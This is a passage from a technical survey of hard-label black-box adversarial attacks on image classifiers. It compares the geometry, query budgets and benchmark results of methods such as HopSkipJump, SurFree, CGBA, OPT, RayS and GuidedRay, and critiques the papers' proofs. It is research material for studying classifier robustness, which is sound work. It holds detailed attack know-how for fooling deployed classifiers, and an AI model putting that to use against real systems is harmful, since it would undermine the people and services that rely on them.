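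Chen and colleagues measured the saving in queries by running both attacks on 1,000 images from each of three small-image data sets and on 100 ImageNet photographs. These are the median L2 distances for a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
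| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

For both goals, HopSkipJump did better with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack with 20,000. Rahmati and colleagues found the same on their own 350 images, where the median distance was 4.01 for HopSkipJump after 5,000 queries and 5.13 for the Boundary Attack after 20,000. The fourfold reduction in queries therefore looks reliable. The absolute distances are less certain, since two later groups got about 1.8 for HopSkipJump after 20,000 queries, more than twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Brendel and colleagues' illustrated run was far from typical. It was down to 2.2 levels per value after 5,601 queries, while the Boundary Attack's median of 31.95 in the table corresponds to 21 levels.

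HopSkipJump saves time as well as queries, because the attacker can send all the probes of a round at once. In the Boundary Attack, each step depends on the answer to the previous one. In Rahmati and colleagues' test, 20,000 queries took 42 rounds with HopSkipJump and 800 with the Boundary Attack.

The loop doesn't strictly need a smooth boundary. Chen and colleagues also attacked a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, on images of handwritten digits. The classifier first turned every pixel black or white, and its boundary consists of flat pieces and corners. HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. Averaging the labels over many random probes apparently gives a useful direction even when the slope is zero almost everywhere.

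### GeoDA's flat boundary

GeoDA uses the same kind of estimate but forgets the current position. The attacker returns to the original image and searches for the boundary along the estimated normal:

$$b_{t+1} = x_0 + r\,\hat{w}_t,$$

where $r$ is the smallest distance at which the label changes. If the boundary is flat and the estimate exact, this is the nearest boundary point, and a single round is enough. In the two-pixel example, GeoDA goes straight from 58.9 to 31.6. For an L∞ attack, it moves every value by the same amount in the direction of its estimated sign.

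GeoDA depends heavily on how accurate the estimate is. If the nearest point on a flat boundary is at distance $h$, and the cosine between the estimate and the normal is $c$, the boundary is $h/c$ away in the estimated direction. A hundred probes of a whole photograph give a cosine of about 0.02, so the crossing would be 50 times as far away as the nearest boundary point. HopSkipJump benefits more from the same estimate because it adds the estimate to a direction that is already useful. Even with as many probes as dimensions, GeoDA's crossing is about 1.6 times as far away as the nearest boundary point. This helps explain why GeoDA works in a small subspace and saves its largest batches for the end. Rahmati and colleagues also suggest reusing estimates from earlier rounds.

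For a curved boundary, GeoDA provably converges to the shortest L2 perturbation if the attacker has unlimited queries and the distance from the original image to the nearest boundary point is less than the boundary's radius of curvature. The distance condition is plausible for untargeted attacks, where this distance is tiny, but much less certain for targeted ones.

### SurFree and the circle

An attack that estimates the normal gets no closer to the original image while it sends the probes. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer point out the resulting plateaus in distance in *SurFree*, and their attack uses no queries to estimate the normal.

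SurFree chooses a random direction perpendicular to the line from the original to the current boundary point. The line and the direction define a plane, in which the attacker searches along the circle whose diameter runs from the original to the boundary point. At an angle $\theta$ from the line, measured at the original, the point on the circle is $D\cos\theta$ from the original, so every other point on the circle is closer than the boundary point. If the boundary is a straight line within the plane, the point where the circle crosses it again is the closest boundary point in that plane, because a triangle inscribed in a semicircle has a right angle. The label changes only once on the way to that point, so bisection on the angle finds it.

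The attacker doesn't know which way to turn, so they test three angles on each side, starting with the largest. If all six fail, they drop the direction and draw another. If one passes, they refine the angle with up to ten steps of bisection. On a flat boundary, the attacker would reach the nearest point exactly after going through all $N-1$ perpendicular directions, but a photograph has 150,527 of them. On a smooth convex boundary, they would have to go through the directions repeatedly and might still end in a local minimum.

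On a flat boundary, while the image is still far away, fully searching one random direction helps about as much as 1.6 probes in an estimate of the normal, by the previous section's formula, but takes several times as many queries. SurFree still did well with small budgets when Maho and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on 350 ImageNet images, giving all attacks the same starting image. The table shows how often each attack got within an L2 distance of 10.

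| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13% | 23% | 40% |
| GeoDA | 25% | 52% | 70% |
| QEBA | 32% | 46% | 69% |
| SurFree | 44% | 57% | 73% |

QEBA, a version of HopSkipJump that draws its probes from a subspace, overtook SurFree at about 3,750 queries. After 10,000 queries, its mean distance from the original image was 2.09, compared with 2.72 for SurFree and 4.63 for GeoDA.

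SurFree leads early partly because it draws its directions from the lower frequencies of 8-by-8 pixel blocks and makes them stronger where the original image has more detail. With random directions over all pixels, its mean distance after 1,000 queries was 17.2 instead of 10.2. Results also varied widely between images. After 1,000 queries on a picture of a chickadee, SurFree's distance was 0.9 and QEBA's was 20.8, but on a king penguin SurFree's was 5.4 and QEBA's was 2.6.

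Maho and colleagues tested the flat-boundary assumption by adding a correction for curvature, taken from John Earl's attack on watermarks. The correction finds a third boundary point halfway between the first two, fits a parabola to the three points' distances from the original image, and moves to the parabola's minimum. On handwritten digits, this often reduced the distance further in a step, but the two extra bisections used so many queries that the attack became slower overall.

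### The Triangle Attack

In *Triangle Attack*, the original, the current image and the next one form the corners of a triangle. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Triangle Attack*, write $\beta$ for the angle at the original and $\alpha$ for the angle at the next image. By the law of sines, the new distance is

$$D' = D\,\frac{\sin(\alpha+\beta)}{\sin\alpha},$$

which is smaller than $D$ when $\beta + 2\alpha > 180°$. With $\alpha = 90°$, it equals $D\cos\beta$, which is exactly SurFree's circle. A larger $\alpha$ puts the next image inside the circle and a smaller one puts it outside. At $\beta = 30°$, the distance shrinks to 87% of its previous value for $\alpha = 90°$, to 78% for 100° and to 95% for 80°.

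The attacker draws a random direction from the lowest tenth of the image's frequencies and tries the smallest permitted $\beta$ on both sides. If neither image passes, the attacker tries another direction. If one does, the attacker uses bisection to search for a larger $\beta$. $\alpha$ rises a little after every success and falls by a smaller amount after every failure. The attack never brings the image exactly to the boundary, because Wang and colleagues consider that a waste of queries.

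This saves queries early but hinders the attack later, because $\beta$ never falls below 11.25° and the attack can't make fine adjustments. On a flat boundary, a new image at that angle can pass without being further away only if the best turn in the plane is at least half as large, 5.6°. With about 15,000 frequencies and a boundary normal spread evenly over them, roughly one random direction in four allows such a turn when the image is at ten times the shortest distance. At three times the shortest distance, only about one in 50,000 does.

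A second weakness is the rule for $\alpha$, which assumes that moving outwards makes an image more likely to pass. *Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sketches boundaries for which this is false. If the region with the acceptable label is a narrow band, an image can fail because it is too far out. Lowering $\alpha$ then moves it further out, and the attack can use up its queries without finding the band.

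They address this by learning from past queries whether to raise or lower $\alpha$, and report similar or better success with half as many queries. Oddly, though, the published algorithm gives a success a reward of minus the distance and a failure a reward of zero, so simply maximising the reward would favour failure.

### Tangent and CGBA

The Tangent Attack changes only HopSkipJump's third step. The attacker imagines a hemisphere around the current boundary point, on the passing side, and moves to the point where a line from the original image just touches it. If the boundary is flat and the estimated normal is exact, no other point on the hemisphere leads to a boundary crossing closer to the original. Suppose the nearest point on such a boundary is at distance 1 from the original, and the current boundary point is at distance 3 from that nearest point. With a step of half the current distance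 to the original, HopSkipJump's next boundary point is 1.53 from the original and the Tangent Attack's is 1.34.

In a large image, the advantage mostly disappears. The estimated normal is almost perpendicular to the current direction, and the two methods differ only in how far they turn towards it. For a step of half the current distance, HopSkipJump turns by 26.6° and the Tangent Attack by 30°.

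CGBA, by Reza and colleagues, combines SurFree's circle with an estimate of the normal. The circle lies in the plane containing the current direction and the estimated normal, so the attacker knows which way to turn. They try angles of 45°, 67.5° and so on until an image is no longer adversarial, then bisect along the circle. Every point tried is closer to the original image than the current one. On a flat boundary, the search finds the closest boundary point in the plane even if the estimate is poor, whereas GeoDA searches only along the estimated direction, which determines the distance it reaches.

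Reza and colleagues compared these attacks on four networks, using 1,000 ImageNet images for untargeted attacks and 1,000 pairs for targeted ones. They used a generalised version of the Tangent Attack, and tested GeoDA, Triangle and SurFree only as untargeted attacks. The table shows median L2 distances for ResNet-50. CGBA-H is a variant of CGBA for curved boundaries.

| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | Targeted, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
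|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 64.27 | 34.58 | 7.99 |
| Tangent | 13.98 | 3.77 | 1.70 | 63.09 | 31.94 | 7.87 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 | – | – | – |
| Triangle | 6.26 | 5.39 | 4.73 | – | – | – |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 | – | – | – |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 78.99 | 41.71 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.62 | 56.01 | 21.83 | 4.03 |

The untargeted results are consistent with the geometry. Tangent and HopSkipJump perform nearly equally. Triangle starts well but stalls at about eight times the distance that CGBA reaches. GeoDA also levels off, as expected for an attack limited by its subspace and the accuracy of each estimate.

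CGBA's lead over HopSkipJump is partly due to its smaller subspace. CGBA probed only 9,408 dimensions, while HopSkipJump probed the whole image. In a separate test on 100 images, Reza and colleagues let CGBA use more than half of all dimensions. Its median after 1,000 queries was 10.49, worse than SurFree's 8.93 under the same conditions. By 2,500 queries, CGBA was ahead again, at 4.09 against 4.79. Estimating the normal is therefore a good use of queries, but when few queries are available, this holds only if the subspace is also small.

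### Curved boundaries and targeted attacks

The region the attacker must reach has a different shape in untargeted and targeted attacks. In an untargeted attack on an ImageNet network, any of the 999 other labels will do, so this region surrounds that of the original class on nearly all sides. In a targeted attack, the attacker has to enter the region of a single class, which may be narrow and strongly curved.

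An example with two pixel values shows how this affects each method. The target class occupies a disc of radius 1 whose centre is 4 from the original, so the nearest boundary point is 3 away. The attacker is at a boundary point 3.61 from the original, 60° round the disc from the nearest one, and knows the normal exactly.

- **GeoDA** draws a line from the original parallel to the normal. The line passes 3.5 from the disc's centre and never enters the disc.
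- **HopSkipJump** first tries a step of 3.61, which goes right through the disc and out again. Half that step stays inside, and bisection back towards the original ends 3.17 away.
- **CGBA** follows the circle until it leaves the disc, at a point 3.27 away.

CGBA-H handles this case better. It starts with half the angle between the current direction and the normal and keeps halving it until the image on the circle is adversarial. It then bisects in a straight line towards the original, as HopSkipJump does. In the example, the second angle works and the attack ends 3.04 from the original. Using these smaller angles is a disadvantage when the boundary is flat.

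| Attack | Flat boundary: start 58.9, nearest 31.6 | Disc: start 3.61, nearest 3.00 |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 36.1 | 3.17 |
| GeoDA | 31.6 | no crossing |
| CGBA | 31.6 | 3.27 |
| CGBA-H | 36.1 | 3.04 |

Reza and colleagues looked for this difference in a real network. They used five random images for untargeted attacks and five random pairs for targeted ones. In each case they estimated the normal from 400 queries and traced the boundary in the plane that CGBA searches. The untargeted boundaries curved little, while the targeted ones curved strongly around a narrow region. Ten cases are few, but the results of a larger test are consistent with them. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, CGBA did worse than HopSkipJump up to 7,500 queries and overtook it only at 10,000. CGBA-H reached the smallest distance in targeted attacks on all four networks at every budget. Reza and colleagues suggest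 that the boundary looks flatter from the original image once the attack has found a good boundary point, which would explain why CGBA catches up.

Curvature also matters at the start of untargeted attacks. With 1,000 queries, CGBA-H did better than CGBA on all four networks. The difference was slight on three of them but large on the vision transformer, at 8.35 against 10.62. With 20,000 queries, CGBA was slightly ahead on all four.

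TtBA, the "two-thirds bridge" attack of 2025, chooses its angle by measuring the boundary instead of following a fixed rule. It mixes the estimated normal into the current direction and uses bisection to find the weight on the normal at which the boundary is as far away as it is in the current direction. It then uses two-thirds of that weight. If the distance dips only once between the current direction and the equal-distance one, the best direction lies between them, whether the boundary is flat or curved. If the distance dips several times, as it might when the target region is patchy, the two-thirds point could miss the deepest dip.

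## Searching for the direction in which the boundary is nearest

Some attacks keep only a direction from the original image. The attacker measures how far away the boundary is in that direction, then turns towards directions in which it is nearer. HopSkipJump and most of the geometric attacks instead keep an image at the boundary and move it towards the original. Ma and colleagues call the first approach ray search and the second boundary search.

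### The distance as a function of the direction

Let $\theta$ now stand for a direction, written as a list of $N$ numbers. The distance to the boundary in that direction is

$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 \;:\; x_0 + \lambda\,\frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert_2}\ \text{has an acceptable label}\right\}.$$

The attacker looks for the direction $\theta$ with the smallest distance $g(\theta)$ to the boundary. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) introduced this formulation for classifiers in an attack called OPT. Comesaña and colleagues had already minimised the square of the same distance in a 2006 attack on watermark detectors, but the OPT paper does not cite their work.

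Unlike the label, the distance $g$ usually changes a little whenever the direction does, so the attacker can follow its slope. In the two-pixel example, where the original is (80, 60) and the label changes at $3x_1 + x_2 = 400$, the boundary is 35.4 levels away in the direction (1, 1) and 34.6 away in the direction (1.1, 1). The attacker can tell that the boundary is nearer in the second direction, even though each query returned only a yes or a no.

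Computing each value of $g$ requires a line search. For the first direction, Cheng and colleagues query at equal steps outwards until the label changes, then bisect. For later directions, they start at the previous distance and move in or out by 1% at a time until they have images on both sides of the boundary. At a distance of 20, these two images are 0.2 apart, and halving the gap eight times, with one query each time, brings them within 0.001 of each other. Including the two queries used to find the interval, one value of $g$ takes about ten queries.

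The two families are similar in that HopSkipJump also ends each round by bisecting towards the original image, so its boundary point always defines a direction. Ray search adds a measure that the attacker can compare between any two directions, namely the distance to the boundary along each. The attacker can therefore use standard methods for minimising a function of unknown slope, along with their convergence proofs.

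### OPT

OPT estimates the gradient of $g$ by trying small random turns. For a random vector $u$ it computes

$$\frac{g(\theta + \beta u) - g(\theta)}{\beta}\,u, \qquad \beta = 0.005,$$

averages 20 such terms, and moves $\theta$ against the average. Dividing by 0.005 multiplies any error in $g$ by 200, so a rough line search would ruin the estimate. At ten queries per value, one gradient takes about 200 queries, and the search for a good step length takes more.

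Cheng and colleagues prove that the method converges to a point where $g$ is level if the gradient of $g$ changes at a limited rate and the line searches are accurate enough. This point may be a local minimum rather than the nearest boundary point. The average squared length of the gradient falls below $\delta^2$ after a number of rounds at most proportional to $N/\delta^2$. Making the line searches accurate enough adds only a logarithmic number of queries to each search.

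The OPT paper compares OPT with the Boundary Attack on 100 images from each of three data sets. On handwritten digits, OPT reached an average L2 distance of 1.05 after about 52,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 1.11 after 143,000. The saving in queries was smaller on ImageNet, where OPT reached 3.11 after 237,000 queries and the Boundary Attack reached 3.77 after 261,000. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, OPT's final distance was slightly larger than the Boundary Attack's. According to the paper's summary, OPT needs three to four times fewer queries, but only the results on digits come near that.

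Gradient-boosted trees were a more distinctive test of OPT because they have no useful gradient, even for someone who has the model. Such a classifier adds up the outputs of many decision trees, so its score is a step function. Its regions still have boundaries at measurable distances, and OPT needs only those distances. Against a tree model that classified 98.1% of the digits correctly, OPT reached an average distance of 0.61 after about 5,100 queries and 0.55 after 32,000. Against the neural network for the same digits, the distance was still 1.01 after 126,000 queries. On HIGGS, a two-class data set from particle physics, the distance for the tree model fell from 0.35 after 4,200 queries to 0.17 after 30,000.

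### Where the distance jumps or is infinite

The function $g$ is not always continuous, although Cheng and colleagues describe it as "usually continuous" and plot two-dimensional examples, including one for boosted trees, where it is. In the previous section's example, the target region is a disc of radius 1 with its centre 4 away from the original. A ray from the original enters the disc only if it points within 14.5° of the centre. At that limit $g$ is 3.87, and beyond it $g$ is infinite, because the ray never meets the target class. The attacker's direction in that example was 13.9° from the centre line, so turning it outwards by 0.6° would have made the ray miss the disc. If another piece of the target region lay behind the disc, $g$ would jump to the distance to that piece instead.

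The slope of $g$ grows without limit just before the jump. This violates the assumption behind the convergence proof and the weaker assumption behind the slower convergence rate that Cheng and colleagues give for non-smooth functions. Tree models have many corners where a ray can narrowly miss a region in the same way.

OPT points its first direction at an image with an acceptable label, so the distance to the boundary is finite at the start. That distance can still jump later. A jump from 3.87 to 10 across a turn of size 0.005 gives a slope of over 1,200, which would outweigh the other 19 terms in the average. Ma and colleagues therefore cap the length of the estimated gradient in their attacks.

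### Sign-OPT: one query per direction

Sign-OPT, published in 2020 by a team that again included Minhao Cheng, measures only whether a turn helps. The attacker knows $g(\theta)$ for the current direction, turns slightly to $\theta + \sigma u$, and queries the image at the old distance:

$$x_0 + g(\theta)\,\frac{\theta + \sigma u}{\lVert \theta + \sigma u\rVert_2}.$$

If the image passes, the boundary in the new direction is no further away. If it fails, the boundary is usually further. The attacker adds up the random vectors that passed, subtracts those that failed, and turns the search direction towards the resulting vector. Liu and colleagues give 200 as the usual number of vectors per estimate. An infinite $g$ does little harm here because it counts as only one failure.

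Ma and colleagues write that this rule significantly reduces the accuracy of the gradient estimate. That is true for a given number of random vectors, but a fair comparison gives both methods the same number of queries. In a photograph with 150,528 values, Sign-OPT is then more accurate. With 200 queries it can collect 200 signs, and its estimate has an expected cosine of about 0.029 with the true gradient. OPT can measure only about 20 slopes with those queries, which gives an expected cosine of about 0.012.

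Sign-OPT's queries resemble HopSkipJump's probes, except that they all lie at the same distance from the original image, and the two attacks give similar results. In Ma and colleagues' test on the vision transformer, the mean distance after 1,000 queries was 51.1 for Sign-OPT and 37.8 for HopSkipJump. After 5,000 queries it was 8.6 for Sign-OPT and 9.0 for HopSkipJump, and Sign-OPT's mean distance remained smaller up to 10,000 queries.

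### RayS: only plus and minus one

OPT and Sign-OPT adjust $N$ continuous numbers, whereas RayS, which Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu also published in 2020, allows each component of $\theta$ to be only +1 or −1. It moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount $r$, to $x_0 + r\theta$, and looks for the signs that reach the boundary at the smallest $r$. This suits the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any value, so changing one value by less than the others would not reduce it.

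There are $2^N$ such directions. RayS starts with all signs positive. It flips the signs in the first half of the list, then the second half, then each quarter, and so on in smaller blocks, keeping a flip only if the boundary is nearer in the new direction. Suppose an image has four values of 0.25, the score must rise by 0.7 to change the label, and the hidden weights are 2, 1, 1 and −3.

| Signs tried | Rise in score per unit of $r$ | Boundary at $r$ | Decision |
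|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 1 | 0.70 | start |
| − − + + | −5 | never | reject |
| + + − − | 5 | 0.14 | keep |
| − + − − | 1 | beyond 0.14 | reject |
| + − − − | 3 | beyond 0.14 | reject |
| + + + − | 7 | 0.10 | keep |
| + + + + | 1 | beyond 0.10 | reject |

The search finds the best of the 16 directions in six flips. One query at the current best distance is enough to reject a flip, even one for which $g$ is infinite, so only flips that reduce the distance need a full bisection.

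The third row also shows a weakness. Flipping the second half corrected the fourth sign but made the third wrong, so part of the gain was lost until flipping a smaller block corrected the third sign. Liu and colleagues call this gain cancellation. It matters less when neighbouring values have similar sensitivities, as they tend to in photographs.

### ADBA: comparing two directions without measuring either

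*ADBA*, by Wang, Zuo and colleagues, keeps the shrinking blocks but does not measure exact distances to the boundary. The attack flips two neighbouring blocks separately to get two candidate directions. It then looks for a distance at which only one candidate passes, trying a shorter distance if both pass and a longer one if both fail. The candidate that passes has the nearer boundary.

Suppose the best distance so far is 0.40, and the candidates' boundaries are at 0.31 and 0.26, which the attacker doesn't know.

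| Distance tested | First candidate | Second candidate | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | passes | passes | 2 |
| 0.20 | fails | fails | 4 |
| 0.30 | fails | passes | 6 |

After six queries, the attacker knows that the boundary is nearer in the second candidate direction. Locating both boundaries to within 0.001 would have taken nine halvings each, or 20 queries with the two initial checks. If both candidates fail the initial check at 0.40, the attacker drops them after two queries.

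The saving comes at a price. The attacker records 0.30 as the new best distance, not the true 0.26, so a later candidate with its boundary at 0.28 would replace a better direction. Wang and colleagues accept this because, in their preliminary experiments, checking for it doubled the queries and improved the distance very little. (Their printed pseudocode also updates the search interval in the wrong order and would look for the answer in the wrong half. The accompanying text has it right.)

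A refined version, ADBA-md, chooses the test distance most likely to separate the two candidates. If each boundary independently has a chance $a$ of lying below that distance, exactly one candidate passes with probability $2a(1-a)$, which is largest, at one half, when the distance is the median. Separating the candidates then takes two attempts on average, or four queries. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to measured boundary distances, and its median is at about 73% of the current best distance. In the example, ADBA-md would test 0.29 straight after 0.40 and separate the candidates in four queries.

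The assumption of independence is doubtful because the two candidates differ in sign in only two blocks. In the experiments, ADBA-md averaged 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round, which Wang and colleagues present as agreement with the theory. However, those averages include rounds that ended after two queries because neither candidate helped, and the theoretical calculation excludes those rounds.

The saving in queries is well supported. Wang and colleagues attacked six networks with 1,000 ImageNet images each, allowing 10,000 queries and an L∞ distance of 0.05. On ResNet-50, RayS succeeded for 98.8% of images with an average of 1,244 queries, ADBA for 99.1% with 794, and ADBA-md for 99.5% with 686. The average ADBA-md attack on this network lasted about 198 rounds and was still flipping the signs of blocks of 588 values when it ended, so it was far from finding the sign for each pixel.

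OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump succeeded for only 9% to 43% of images in the same test. OPT and Sign-OPT were designed for the L2 distance, so their low success rates here are weak evidence about their quality. The mean and median for RayS on DenseNet-161 are identical to those for HopSkipJump on Inception-v3, so one of the two results is probably a copying error.

### Directions borrowed from other models

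The surrogate gradients that Ma and colleagues add to the random probes have to be gradients of $g$, but $g$ comes out of a bisection, which has no gradient to compute. They solve this by finding the boundary on the surrogate along the same ray. Let $m(\theta, \lambda)$ be the surrogate's score for the original class minus its highest other score, at distance $\lambda$ in direction $\theta$. On the surrogate's boundary $m$ is zero, and it must stay zero when the direction changes, so

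$$\nabla g = -\frac{\nabla_\theta\, m}{\partial m/\partial \lambda}.$$

Because the denominator is a single number, one backward pass through the surrogate gives the direction of $\nabla g$. In a targeted attack, the ray may never enter the target class on the surrogate, which makes the surrogate's $g$ infinite. When this happens, Ma and colleagues use a different target class on the surrogate.

Prior-OPT, described earlier, uses bisection to weight the surrogate's direction. Prior-Sign-OPT, a version that uses fewer queries, treats that direction as one more vector whose sign it finds with one query. Against a Swin Transformer, the mean distance after 10,000 queries was 9.9 without surrogates. Prior-OPT reduced it to 9.6 with a surrogate ResNet-50, to 4.9 with a ConViT added, and to 2.6 with five surrogates. Against a ResNet-101, the fourth and fifth surrogates barely reduced the distance.

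In targeted attacks, Prior-Sign-OPT, which needs fewer queries per estimate, did better than Prior-OPT in the long run. On the vision transformer, Prior-Sign-OPT with two surrogates reached 7.5 after 20,000 queries, slightly better than random vectors alone, which Prior-OPT had failed to beat.

### Adding momentum

All these attacks forget each step once they have taken it. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, add a memory. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a second vector $m_t$ that accumulates past moves, and in each round it

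1. mixes the current direction and the memory into a look-ahead direction, $(1-\alpha_t)\theta_t + \alpha_t m_t$;
2. estimates the gradient there from signs, as Sign-OPT does, and measures the slope along the estimate by line search;
3. takes a small step from the look-ahead direction to get $\theta_{t+1}$, and updates the memory with a much larger one.

An estimate from few random vectors captures only a small part of the gradient on average, so the memory's step is made larger to correct for this. With 200 vectors and an image of 150,528 values, the correction multiplies the estimate by about 1,200. A single corrected estimate is extremely noisy, but the errors average out over many rounds.

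Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the attack closes the gap to the best distance at a rate of $1/T^2$ after $T$ rounds, compared with $(\ln T)/T$ for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that $g$ is smooth and convex, meaning that its value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values there. But $g$ depends only on the direction of $\theta$, not its length, and such a function is convex only if it is constant. In the two-pixel example, the distances for (3, 1) and (0, 99) are 31.6 and 100. The distance at their midpoint, (1.5, 50), is 91.8, which is above their average of 65.8. The theorem may explain where the idea came from, but its guarantee does not apply to the attack.

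The support for the claim has to come from experiments. The table shows mean L2 distances for 1,000 ImageNet images, after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. "Subspace" means the attack draws its random vectors from a subspace of 9,408 dimensions, and PARS-OPT is the version with surrogates.

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, untargeted | Swin, targeted |
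|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 11.65 | 19.52 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| QEBA (subspace) | 3.66 | 9.25 | 7.02 | 8.91 |
| CGBA-H (subspace) | 4.10 | 11.56 | 7.81 | 10.83 |
| ARS-OPT (subspace) | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 | 6.90 |

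Momentum helps most in targeted attacks, where Sign-OPT seems to get stuck. In targeted attacks on the Swin Transformer, ARS-OPT's distance was about a third of Sign-OPT's. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, it was slightly worse than Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries on. Using a smaller subspace often matters as much as momentum, so the subspace version is more fairly compared with QEBA and CGBA-H, which also use one. The subspace version clearly beat both on three of the four tests, but QEBA was ahead at every budget in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4.

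### The theory behind sign flipping

Liu and colleagues' query-efficient attack of January 2026 builds on RayS and ADBA. They argue that flipping signs works because the flips approximate the signs of the true gradient, which the fast gradient sign method uses directly. Their bound for random guessing, mentioned earlier, gives about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ directions for an even chance of finding one with a cosine of at least 0.1, for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. The bound is loose, since a direct calculation with the normal distribution gives about 46 million, but both numbers are too large for a practical attack.

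For the version with blocks, they prove that the final direction $\theta$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L)\cdot\theta \;\geq\; \frac{\lVert\nabla L\rVert_1}{G_{\max}}\,(1-\varpi),$$

where $L$ is the classifier's error, $\lVert\nabla L\rVert_1$ the sum of the absolute sensitivities, $G_{\max}$ a limit on the largest one, and $\varpi$ the accumulated error from choosing blocks that were not the best. Even with $\varpi = 0$ the guarantee is modest. If the sensitivities of a photograph were spread like Gaussian numbers, it would promise about 59% correct signs. If $\varpi$ exceeds 1, it promises nothing. Partial agreement can be enough, though: Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the correct signs for the top 20% to 30% of the gradient gave success rates above 70%.

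The theory led to two changes. One is that the attack flips whole runs of neighbouring values that have the same sign in the noise-matched starting direction, instead of cutting the image into equal blocks. This leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 units, depending on the block size used to make the noise, instead of 150,000 separate values. It also avoids splitting up values that belong together.

The other change is to the starting direction, where the theory is weaker than the experimental evidence. Liu and colleagues prove that noise with the right frequency profile agrees with the gradient's signs more often than not, provided the noise and the gradient are positively correlated. But the procedure draws the noise with zero mean and without knowledge of the gradient, so any noise pattern and its opposite are equally likely. The expected agreement on any given image is therefore no better than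 chance, whatever the profile. A matching profile can still make agreement or disagreement stronger, which helps an attacker who tests several directions and keeps the best.

The frequencies in images also match the sensitivities of networks less consistently than the paper suggests. Liu and colleagues measured the correlation between the two using ordinary photographs. For brightness, which matters far more to the networks than colour, it was 0.81 for a vision transformer but only 0.03 for ResNet-50. Yet ResNet-50 is the network on which the matched noise nearly halved the distance to the boundary, so something other than this correlation must contribute to the noise's success.

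### Finding a direction at all in targeted attacks

For a targeted attack in the ±1 setting, $g$ is infinite in most directions. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 5,000 images from each of three data sets. For each direction, they took the signs of the difference between the original and another picture, from either the target class or some other class, and scanned 200 distances along the ray.

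| Data set | Other class: rays that reach the target | Target class: rays that reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 10.1% |

Even using a picture of the target class to choose the direction usually fails, because keeping only the sign of each value's change discards its size. Following the straight line to the picture would always reach the target class.

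GuidedRay, published in September 2026, therefore spends its first queries on finding any direction with a finite $g$. It alters a target-class picture by adding noise, rotating, cropping or shifting colours, and uses the signs of the difference between the altered picture and the image under attack as a direction. One query then tests the direction at the L2 distance between the two images. If the classifier returns the target class, the attack bisects along the ray and continues with RayS. If not, it discards the direction, even though it might have worked at another distance. After a set number of failures, the method falls back on the all-positive direction with an infinite starting distance. In the targeted experiments that number equalled the whole query budget, so no queries were left for the fallback.

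Variety among the candidate directions matters more than the quality of each one. On CIFAR-10, sets of 200 similar directions contained at least one that reached the target class in 73% of trials, compared with 98% for sets of 200 varied directions. Individual directions succeeded at almost the same rate in both kinds of set. On ImageNet, sets of 200 varied directions succeeded in 55% of trials, compared with 6% for the directions that RayS generates.

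Yuan and colleagues then ran full targeted attacks on 1,000 images per data set with 5,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded for 81.0% of images, the best competing attack for 69.5% and RayS for 38.9%. On ImageNet, GuidedRay succeeded for 40.2%, HopSkipJump for 35.5% and RayS for none. The ImageNet limit was 0.2, or 51 of 255 levels, which is four times the limit Wang and colleagues set for ADBA and large enough to leave plainly visible changes. GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet rose to 77.4% when it started from 30 target-class pictures instead of one, but the competing attacks had only one picture each.

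## How many queries an attack needs, in theory and on real systems

The number of queries an attack needs depends partly on how researchers measure success. Some fix the query budget and report the mean or median distance the attack reached over the test images. Others also set a maximum distance and report the share of images on which the attack came within it. A third measure is the number of queries the attack made before it first came within such a distance.

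A few bad cases can dominate a mean distance. If an attack reaches a distance of 1 on 95 images but remains at 60 on the other five, its mean is 3.95 and its median is 1. The average number of queries can also mislead, because it usually covers only the images on which the attack succeeded, so an attack that fails on every hard image seems to need few queries.

Park, Miller and McLaughlin show how much this matters in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*. They ran untargeted attacks on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and counted an attack as successful when the perturbation's L2 length was at most a tenth of the original image's. For a photograph whose pixel values have a root-mean-square of 0.5, that limit is about 19. The last column below, derived from their success rates, gives the number of queries by which each attack had reached half of its eventual successes.

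| Attack | 100 queries | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | Half of the successes by |
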